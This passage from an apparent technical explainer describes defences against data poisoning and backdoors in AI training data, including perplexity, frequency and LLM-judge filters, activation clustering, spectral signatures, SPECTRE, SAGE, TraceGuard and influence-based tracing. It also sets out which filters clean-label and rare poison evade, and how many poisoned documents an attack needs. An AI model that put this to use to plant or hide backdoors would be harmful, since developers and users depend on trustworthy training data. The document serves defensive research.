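DCLM removed almost all of the poison, but also almost all of the genuine documentation that the poison resembles (first and last rows). FineWeb kept a larger share of the poison than of the genuine documentation. A learned quality score did no better. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier directly, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain prose scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

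Zhang and colleagues also checked their simulated survival rates against a real dataset, which is rarely done. Nepenthes, another of the tools, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They searched more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb dataset and found one page from the maze. The crawl it came from had captured 34 such pages, and their copy of FineWeb's pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so they would expect about one to survive.

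Ordinary quality filters can stop crude poisoning attacks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) studied an attack whose designers did not try to disguise the text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality.

### Improbable text

A filter aimed at poison can look for text with high perplexity. To calculate it, a trusted model reads the text and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

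perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a strange word with a probability of 1/8,000 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 40.

One strange word has little effect on the perplexity of a long document. If a text of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 30, replacing one typical token with a word whose probability is one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 30.3. A filter that scores whole documents could catch pages of gibberish but would probably miss a single trigger word. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small effect even in short film reviews, where adding a rare trigger word reduced the share that passed their filters by only 3.4 percentage points. The perplexity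 filter, which the public pipelines leave out, accounted for the entire reduction.

ONION, a defence from 2021, tests each word separately. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, it deletes one word at a time and measures how much the perplexity changes. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Take the sentence "The film was cf wonderful", with invented numbers. If its perplexity is 310, and deleting "cf" lowers it to 45, then "cf" scores 265. Deleting "film" might raise the perplexity to 330, for a score of −20. The defender removes any word that scores above a threshold, or rejects the whole example.

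This method works best on short texts, because adding or deleting one word barely changes the score of a long document. It also takes a lot of compute, since a 500-word text must be scored 501 times. That is practical for a fine-tuning set but not for a web crawl.

Both methods assume that poison is less predictable than clean text, which is often untrue. Zhang and colleagues found a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain prose and 42 for real web text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning data, where a filter for high perplexity found few of the poisoned examples at a false positive rate of 5%. Filtering out unusually predictable text might have caught more, but a defender would have to know whether the poison was more or less predictable than clean text, and much harmless text is predictable too.

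### Unusual word frequencies

Another approach is to count words across the whole dataset. A trigger has to appear in many poisoned examples, so it may be far more common in a poisoned dataset than in a clean one of the same kind. For each word, the defender computes

ratio = count in the suspect dataset ÷ count in a trusted reference dataset

and treats a count of zero in the reference as one. Suppose two instruction datasets are the same size. If "because" appears 20,000 times in one and 19,000 in the other, its ratio is close to 1. A made-up word that appears 500 times in the suspect dataset and never in the reference has a ratio of 500. The filter flags every example that contains such a word.

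*Phantom Transfer* tests this filter on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a different, unpoisoned dataset, it flagged 3.6% of the examples.

The method is quick and easy to explain, but it needs a trusted reference that covers the same subjects, or new topics will look like triggers. The trigger also has to stand out. Many harmless words, such as surnames, product codes and misspellings, also occur about 250 times in a billion web pages. A trigger that is a topic or is made of ordinary words may not change any single word's count enough to notice.

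### Wrong labels

Some poisoned examples carry the wrong label, like the image of a 3 labeled as a 7 in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. A defender can look for these by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors, the examples in the dataset that resemble it most. Software first turns every example into a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and measures the distance between the lists. It then finds the k closest examples and computes

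agreement = neighbors with the same label ÷ k

With k = 10, nine or ten of the mislabeled 3's neighbors would probably be correctly labeled 3s, so its agreement would be close to zero. The defender can correct the label, delete the example or ask a person to look at it. Paudice and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2018, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists their work among the defenses that clean a dataset before training.

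The check depends on a good measure of similarity and on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones nearby. It will also flag clean but unusual examples, such as a handwritten 7 that looks like a 1. It helps little with pretraining text, which has no labels, and it cannot find poisoned examples whose labels are correct. For example, the number lists that taught a model to answer in German were all plausible answers to their requests.

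### A language model as judge

A language model can read each example and decide whether it looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* describes a judge, GPT-5.1-mini, that first reads 1,000 examples and lists any suspicious themes, then goes through the whole dataset and removes examples that match the list. On the "BadMagick" dataset, it caught every poisoned example and flagged 6.0% of the rest. Some of those flags were justified because the examples contained other undesirable content. On the dataset with no poison, it flagged 7.8% of examples.

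Judges do much worse when the problem is hard to see. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Each looked like a normal contribution, but together they made the model leak other people's training data. The researchers tried a language model as judge and three anomaly detectors, which flag examples that differ from the majority. They scored each method with F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

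F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

The best of the four detectors, an anomaly detector, scored 0.378, where a perfect score is 1. If its precision and true positive rate were equal, it would have found 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and raised about 62 false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for the errors in Poison Fountain's output, using the same written criteria as their human auditors. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human auditors' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Newer models will probably do better, but cost is also a problem, since a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each come to a trillion tokens. It therefore makes sense to use a strong model only for post-training data and for documents that a cheaper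 filter has already flagged.

*Phantom Transfer* also reports a kind of poison that none of the 11 data-level defences it tested reliably removed.

### Checking claims against trusted facts

A well-written false claim can pass every filter described so far. In some fields, software can check claims against a trusted knowledge base, often a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two things and the relationship between them, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". The software extracts each claim from a text, converts it to the same form and flags it if the graph doesn't contain that relationship.

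Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his colleagues studied this defence in a paper on medical misinformation that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. They used the Pile, a popular training dataset, and chose medical topics that appeared in about 4.5% of its documents, according to TechSpot. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a topic with them, and trained models on the result. These models gave more harmful answers on both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

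The team then reduced the amount of misinformation to find the level at which the harm stopped. At the lowest level they tried, 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. A clean model also makes mistakes, so the increase in harmful content is more informative. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8% increase. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned.

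The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content that the poisoned models produced, but it was screening the models' answers, not the training data. An answer to a medical question is short and makes a few claims about known subjects, while a web page may make dozens, some of them as jokes, quotations or reports of what other people wrongly believe. The graph may also lack true claims that are new, so using it to filter training data could remove recent research along with the misinformation. This kind of check seems most practical for narrow fields with well-kept reference works, and for code, where Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions a program calls exist and that the program behaves as it should.

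### How accurate a filter has to be

If n poisoned documents must survive for an attack to work, and the filter has true positive rate t, the attacker has to place

n ÷ (1 − t)

documents. With n = 250, as in the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, a filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000. One that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000.

Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation and draw a pessimistic conclusion. In their example, a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, so the attacker needs about 287 million poisoned tokens, still only 0.00029% of the data. But the work involved matters more than the share. Getting 250,000 documents into a crawl is much harder than getting 250 in, and the larger number is more likely to leave traces, such as repeated passages or a cluster of related websites.

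A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes each poisoned document has the same, independent chance of being caught. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A true positive rate of 99% across 100 known attacks could mean that the filter catches every document from 99 attacks and none from the other. In that case, 250 documents would be enough for the remaining attack to succeed. The rate for each kind of poison is therefore more useful to a developer than an average.

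Raising the true positive rate does not reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Documents | Flagged | Left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean | 999,999,750 | about 10 million | about 990 million |

Deleting everything flagged would stop the attack, but the developer could not tell from the filter's results whether an attack took place, because the filter would also flag 10 million documents in a clean corpus. The false positive rate would have to be about one in four million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

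Using several filters in a row helps. If a second filter with the same rates checks only the flagged documents, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, about 245 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones stay flagged. A third would leave about 243 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents, few enough for people to read. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same unusual documents, so the actual numbers would be worse.

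A filter's flags are much more likely to be correct in post-training, where datasets are small and an attack has to poison a larger share of the examples. Suppose 750 of 150,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned. The same filter flags about 743 poisoned examples and 1,490 clean ones, so about one in three flagged examples is poisoned. A small team could review all of them in a few days.

### What the lost clean data costs

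The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* points out that filters' false positives tend to be legitimate but unusual examples, so removing them makes the data less diverse. Losing 1% of a web corpus to a filter can therefore do more harm than losing a random 1%, which would matter little. In an extreme case, the documentation test by Zhang and colleagues, one pipeline discarded 99.7% of a useful kind of writing.

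Filtering out unusual clean data could make poisoning easier. Halder and colleagues theorize that poison does the most damage to features that appear in few clean examples. A filter that removes half of the clean pages in a small language, or about a rare disease, leaves less data to outweigh any poison it misses. Graf and colleagues already consider smaller languages more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a sizable share of what is online in them.

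Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to reduce a model's capabilities, and they list filters with few false positives as an open research problem. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a poison filter for datasets that combine several kinds of media, warns that removing more data from some sources than others can change the make-up of a corpus. Its tests therefore include datasets with no poison, where everything the filter removes is a mistake. Until better filters exist, a developer could run the same test separately for each language, subject and type of document, then set a looser threshold or add human review wherever the filter removes too much.

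## Using a trained model to find the poisoned examples

Filters that read only the content of training examples miss poison that looks normal. To look for it, a developer can train a model on the suspect data and examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each example. A backdoor works only if the model learns to respond to the trigger, so training tends to make the trigger stand out in the activations even when it is barely visible in the data. The developer scores every example by its activations, deletes the most suspicious ones and trains a new model on the rest.

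Most of the research is on image classifiers, where every example has a class label such as "deer" or "stop sign". The two oldest methods, both from 2018, need those labels because they compare each example only with others in the same class.

### Splitting each class in two

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs, labels them as speed limit signs and adds them to a training set. The trained model answers "speed limit" both for real speed limit signs and for stop signs with the sticker, but it reaches that answer in different ways. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. The method has five steps.

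1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the model and save its activations from the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the middle of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
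5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even from clean data. The quickest check is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. In most of Chen and colleagues' tests, a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. But comparing sizes doesn't help when a large share of the class is poisoned. One class with 30% poison split 71 to 29, much like the most uneven clean classes.

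Another clue is the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so no threshold separated them perfectly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the score worked less well for triggers that arise by accident in models trained on clean data. Image sets with and without these natural triggers had overlapping scores, and many of the clean sets scored among the highest. This fits the theoretical argument that nobody can tell planted patterns from natural ones without assumptions about the data.

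The clusters were very accurate. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. The poisoned reviews were positive ones with an invented signature and the label "negative". A person could easily check the suspicious cluster of 479 reviews, because its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

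These conditions were favorable for detection. Poisoned examples made up 10% to 33% of the target class, and nearly all of them came from a different class, so they looked quite unlike the clean examples.

### Scoring examples along one direction

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also starts with a model trained on the suspect data, but it scores each example instead of sorting the class into two groups. The method then does the following for each class.

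1. Collect the activations of every example in the class from one of the later layers.
2. Subtract the class mean from each example's activations.
3. Find v, the direction in which the examples vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction:

score = ((activations − mean) · v)²

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If the developer expects at most ε poisoned examples, the method removes 1.5 × ε.

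After treating every class this way, the developer retrains the model from scratch.

Here is an invented class of ten examples with two activations each. Examples A to H are clean, and I and J are poisoned. The mean is (8, 8).

| Example | Activations | Minus the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| B | (8, 6) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| C | (6, 7) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| D | (7, 6) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
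| E | (7, 8) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| F | (8, 7) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| G | (5, 9) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| H | (9, 5) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| I (poisoned) | (11, 13) | (3, 5) | 32 |
| J (poisoned) | (13, 11) | (5, 3) | 32 |

The examples vary most along the diagonal where both activations rise together, so v = (1/√2, 1/√2). Each example's score is the sum of the two numbers in the third column, squared and then halved. A developer who expects at most two poisoned examples removes three, which here means I, J and either C or D.

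Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images from one class to another, each with a small mark such as a single colored pixel. In their main results, at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images remained after filtering. When they added 250, usually fewer than 25 remained, though in one case 57 did. The retrained models misclassified marked images about as rarely as a model trained only on clean data. The signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels.

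The method discards a lot of clean data because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose and so removes images from every class. With an allowance of 500 poisoned images, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images would be clean.

It also depends on the poison being far enough from the clean data to affect the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

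‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where the left side is the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned activations, σ² is a ceiling on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε now stands for the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1% the distance rises to 24σ, and at 0.1% to 77σ. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, since the condition guarantees success but is not required for it. Still, the formula shows why rare poison is a problem. A few examples have little effect on the variance of a whole class unless they are extreme.

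### Rescaling the data first

Sometimes the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the poison. In the example above, suppose we move the clean examples G and H to (1, 13) and (13, 1). The mean stays the same, but the class now varies most along the other diagonal, where one activation rises as the other falls. G and H score 72 each in that direction, and the poisoned examples score 2. Removing the top three would delete two clean examples and at most one poisoned one.

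Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by rescaling the activations so that the clean data has the same spread in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening:

rescaled activations = Σ^(−1/2) × (activations − μ)

where μ is the mean of the clean data and Σ is its covariance, a table that records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. In the altered example, the clean examples have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first diagonal and 4.3 along the second. After rescaling, the poisoned examples are 14 units from the clean mean along the first diagonal, while G and H are only 2 units away along the second. The poison now stands out.

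The developer doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE has to estimate μ and Σ from a mix of clean and poisoned data. An ordinary estimate includes the poison, which inflates the apparent spread in the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which limit the effect of a small group of outliers. In one test with 125 poisoned images, rescaling with the ordinary covariance found 51, and rescaling with the robust estimate found 124.

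A network layer can have thousands of activations, and 5,000 images are too few to estimate how all of them vary together, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to fewer dimensions. Its final score also gives extra weight to the directions of greatest variance without relying on the top one alone. In a test with 250 poisoned images carrying two different marks, this score left 30 in the data, compared with 97 for the top direction alone and 69 for a score that weighted all directions equally.

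Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the two older methods on CIFAR-10, using pictures of trucks labeled as deer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after they removed the examples each method flagged and retrained the model.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
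| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Faint stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, each marked with a single pixel, the older methods made the attack stronger than it was with no defence. They deleted clean pictures of deer and kept the poison, which then made up a larger share of the class. Spectral signatures also did much worse with 250 images here than in the tests by Tran and colleagues, who used other classes and marks, so a good result on one attack may not hold for a similar one. The comparison is a little unfair to activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues had it remove a fixed number of examples picked at random from the suspicious cluster.

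SPECTRE can also work out which class the attacker chose, by looking for the class with the highest average score. It was right in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. Knowing the class lets the developer avoid unnecessary deletions from the other nine. The developer still has to supply an estimate of how much poison there is.

### Poison with the right label

By 2026, attackers had better ways to make poisoned examples hard to detect. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on four clean-label backdoors. In these attacks, every poisoned image is correctly labeled and only slightly altered. Each attack altered 500 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with Han and colleagues' own method in the last column.

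| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering nearly stopped the first attack, although accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. It did nothing against the other three, and the likely cause is that the poisoned images were correctly labeled. Chen and colleagues had suggested that their clusters separated so cleanly because mislabeled poison still resembles the class it came from, but a subtly altered deer in the deer class has no other class to resemble. Low numbers can't explain the failure, since 500 poisoned images in a class were plenty for spectral signatures to find a colored pixel in 2018.

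FLARE, a 2025 method that examines every hidden layer instead of only the last, cut the success rate of all four attacks to about 10% or less. But models trained on the remaining data classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly. A filter that discards enough data will defeat almost any attack, so a low attack success rate says little about a filter's quality unless accuracy is also reported.

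### Comparing with verified examples

The methods so far rely on the developer only for an estimate of the amount of poison. An investigator who has examined a few suspicious files by hand may know more. SAGE starts from a small set of training examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, and looks for others like them. By default, the set contains 20 clean images, two from each class, and 2 poisoned ones.

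SAGE does not train a model on the suspect data. It uses a network trained on a separate set of photographs to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For each unverified image, it calculates

poison score = total weight of the verified poisoned images ÷ total weight of all verified images

where each verified image has the weight exp(τ × similarity), so images that resemble the candidate count for more. The number τ controls how much more. SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images would score 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09. To reach 0.5, the 2 poisoned images need as much weight as the 20 clean ones together, which means ten times as much per image.

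Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks without triggers, which make the model misclassify one particular picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 of the 50,000 training images, and 35% to 51% of those removed were clean. EPIC, a 2022 method that drops isolated examples during training, did as well against one of these attacks but discarded about 20,000 images. SAGE's network takes half an hour to train, after which SAGE can check 50,000 images in four minutes.

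SAGE had more trouble with the backdoors in the table above. One still worked 46% of the time, which is too often for a released model. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned examples, but this was enough to cut the success rate of the one attack tested there from 30% to 10%.

SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when it was given clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean examples were picked at random. Presumably SAGE is more likely to mistake clean images for poison when they come from a class with no verified clean example.

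The two poisoned examples that SAGE needs are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of subtly altered images. They also did not test what happens when one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned. The verified poison must also resemble the rest. If an attacker used several kinds, or if there were two attackers, two examples of one kind might reveal little about the others. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators have already confirmed part of an attack and want to find the rest.

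### Images with captions

Models that handle both images and text learn from pairs, usually a picture and its caption, which do not belong to classes. *TraceGuard* searches such data for groups of pairs that could together teach a false association. Like SAGE, it uses networks trained on other data. In this case they are the image and text encoders of CLIP, a published model that places similar content close together. For every pair, TraceGuard finds the ten nearest images and the ten nearest texts and measures six things:

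- whether similar images have similar captions
- whether similar captions have similar images
- whether going from image neighbors to text neighbors leads to the same examples as going the other way round
- how much the similarity drops when it compares the same neighbors in the other medium
- how common the caption's most repeated phrase is in the whole dataset
- whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its image's neighbors better

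Pictures of a beach, a kitchen and a bus might all have captions with the same brand name. The captions are then alike even though the pictures have little in common, and deleting the brand name makes each caption more like those of similar pictures. Any one of these signs could easily have an innocent explanation, so TraceGuard ranks the image-caption pairs in several ways and looks for a group near the top of several rankings. It chooses how much data to remove based on how sharply that group stands out, so the developer doesn't have to guess the amount of poison.

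Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter, which uses pretrained models to check whether image and text agree, removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks worked at most 1% of the time, although one of these had barely worked to begin with.

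A high true positive rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack was as strong after filtering as before. In a separate check, deleting only the poison that TraceGuard had caught left the attack with a 79.0% success rate, while deleting all the poison reduced the rate to 1.6%. The 8.7% that TraceGuard missed was enough to teach the model the false association, consistent with the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

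TraceGuard also missed rare poison. In an attack tested with different amounts of poison, it failed at every tested rate below 5%. Poison in a web-scale dataset would probably be far rarer than that. An attacker who knew the method also evaded it in some tests, though in one of them the changes weakened the attack so much that it hardly worked even without a filter.

On clean data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source datasets and 20% of those in a mixture of sources. A developer therefore cannot conclude that someone attacked the data just because TraceGuard removed much of it. Web data is usually a mixture, so the false positive rate in practice may be closer to 20% than to the average of 5.4%.

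### Tracing a bad output to its causes

Sometimes the developer already has a symptom, such as a specific question to which the model gives a dangerous answer, and wants to know which training examples caused it. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out, but a large dataset would require millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the result without any retraining. Koh and Liang applied this tool from statistics to neural networks in 2017. With the sign chosen so that a positive number means guilt, the formula is

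influence of z = ∇L(z*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Its terms have the following meanings.

- z is a training example, and z* is the symptom, meaning the input together with the bad answer.
- L is the loss, and L(z*) is low when the model is likely to give the bad answer.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example. It lists, for each parameter of the model, how much the loss on z would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
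- ∇L(z*) is the same list for the symptom. The raised ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data holds a parameter firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push on such parameters and enlarges it on the others.

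A large positive influence means that z made the bad answer more likely. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the symptom's gradient is (4, 1), and H has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training example P has the gradient (2, 0), so its influence is 4 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1. Example Q has the gradient (0, 3), so its influence is 1 × 3 ÷ 1 = 3, which makes Q the stronger suspect.

For a large model, the Hessian is the main obstacle. With 13 billion parameters, it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. A cheaper method leaves it out and compares the gradients directly, usually at several checkpoints saved during training:

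similarity score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × ∇L(z*) · ∇L(z))

The learning rate is the size of the training steps at that point. The shortcut can change the answer. In the two-parameter example, P scores 4 × 2 = 8 and Q scores 1 × 3 = 3, so P is the more suspicious of the two.

Even the version that needs less computation is demanding for a language model. The gradient for one document has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a model with 13 billion parameters, it takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients for 100 million documents would take 2.6 exabytes. Computing them without storing them takes about as much work as training on every document once, and the developer has to repeat this for each checkpoint. Since pretraining goes through most of its text only about once, tracing a symptom through the whole corpus could take as much computation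 as the original training run. The developer can reduce the work by using an ordinary text search to find a few thousand documents related to the symptom, then computing gradients only for those. This risks missing poison that has no obvious connection to the symptom, such as the number lists that caused a model to answer in German.

Influence functions have also performed poorly at finding poisoned data. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used them to trace a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, and both precision and true positive rate were below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples working as a group. If 500 images plant a backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has little influence on its own.

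### Clearing the innocent

Shan and colleagues therefore trace groups of examples. Their system works by elimination and needs the trained model, all of its training data, and one input that the model got wrong because of the attack.

1. Sort the training examples into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters.
2. Make the model forget one cluster, using an unlearning method that is much faster than retraining.
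3. Check the known bad input. If the model still gets it wrong in the same way, that cluster was probably not responsible, and the system clears it.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new clusters and repeat until no more of them can be cleared.

The remaining examples are the suspects. In tests on six kinds of attack, covering images and malware detection, at least 98.4% of the suspects were poisoned, and the system found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues emphasize precision because the result may lead to an accusation. Investigators can combine a list of poisoned files with provenance records to identify the supplier who delivered the files or the server that someone broke into.

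They also tried to turn four existing defences, including spectral signatures, into tracing tools. Some worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al.) applies the same idea to federated learning, where no one holds all the training data. Many participants train on their own private data and send only updates to a shared model. The method starts from a misclassified input and identifies the participants whose updates caused the misclassification.

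Tracing needs a symptom to start from, and a well-made backdoor produces none until the attacker uses it. Tracing also finds only the poison behind that symptom, so a second, unrelated backdoor in the same model would remain. A bad output may also be an ordinary mistake rather than the result of poisoning, and a careless investigator could then accuse whoever supplied the clean examples that most influenced it.

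### Retraining without the suspects

Whichever method produced the list of suspects, the developer can test it by training a new model without them. Chen and colleagues use the new model to classify the very examples they left out. If the suspects were clean, it should mostly agree with their labels. If they were stop signs labeled as speed limits, it should recognize them as stop signs, because it has never seen the false labels. For each suspicious cluster they compute

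ratio = suspects that the new model assigns to their own label ÷ suspects that it assigns to the most common other class

and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In their tests, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, a much clearer separation than either cluster size or the silhouette score gave. The test needs no knowledge of the trigger, and it reveals which class the poison came from. But it would probably clear clean-label poison, since a new model ought to agree that a subtly altered deer is a deer.

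If the developer knows the trigger or has a bad output to reproduce, they can test the new model on that directly. A control is important because discarding data at random can also weaken an attack. TraceGuard also trained models after deleting the same number of pairs at random. In one attack, random deletion left the success rate above 87%, while deleting the pairs TraceGuard chose reduced it to about 4%. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs caused the larger drop.

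Some poisoned examples can remain in the training data even if the attack fails after retraining. In the test where spectral signatures missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, the attack failed after retraining because too few of them remained for it to work. If the developer later added data from the same source, any new poisoned images, together with those left over, might be enough for the attack to work again.

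### What carries over to language models

Testing a list of suspect examples this way is practical for an image classifier, which takes hours to retrain, but repeating a large language model's pretraining to check one suspicion is impractical. A developer could instead repeat only the fine-tuning, or train a much smaller model on the same data with and without the suspect examples. The second comparison works only if the smaller model learns the backdoor, and Hu and colleagues found that their smallest model often learned a backdoor much less well than their largest.

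Activations take less compute and storage to collect than gradients. Running a document through a model takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it, and 4,096 activations at two bytes each take up only 8 kilobytes. For 100 million documents, that is about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk.

The lack of class labels is a bigger problem. Without them, the developer would look for one direction of greatest variance across all the text, which would more likely separate English from French, or code from prose, than poison from clean data. The method can tolerate some variety within a class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, it still removed every poisoned image in that class. But a web corpus covers thousands of subjects, and poison in it may be extremely rare. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, their proof would require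 the poisoned and clean averages to be about 1,500σ apart.

Detection is more likely to work on fine-tuning data because the developer can sort the examples into groups that serve as classes. If 750 of 150,000 examples are poisoned, the required distance is about 35σ. Suppose only 3,000 examples contain a command for the agent to run, including all 750 poisoned ones. Poison makes up 25% of that group, and the required distance falls to about 5σ. This works only if the developer groups the data by something the poisoned examples share, so it makes sense to try several groupings, such as the kind of request, the form of the answer and the supplier. Each grouping also adds false positives for people to review.

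For pretraining data, tracing a symptom back to the poisoned documents is probably more realistic than searching for poison in advance. Tracing requires the exact training data, the checkpoints and the record of where each document came from. The symptom may appear months after release, and a developer who has deleted these by then to save storage cannot investigate it.

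## Searching a finished model for hidden triggers

A defender without the training data, such as an outside auditor or a company that downloaded the model, can still search the model itself. Ordinary malware scanners will not find a backdoor because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they look for malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is part of the weights. There are far too many possible inputs to find the trigger by trying them at random, so the defender needs a way to narrow the search.

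### Working backwards to a trigger

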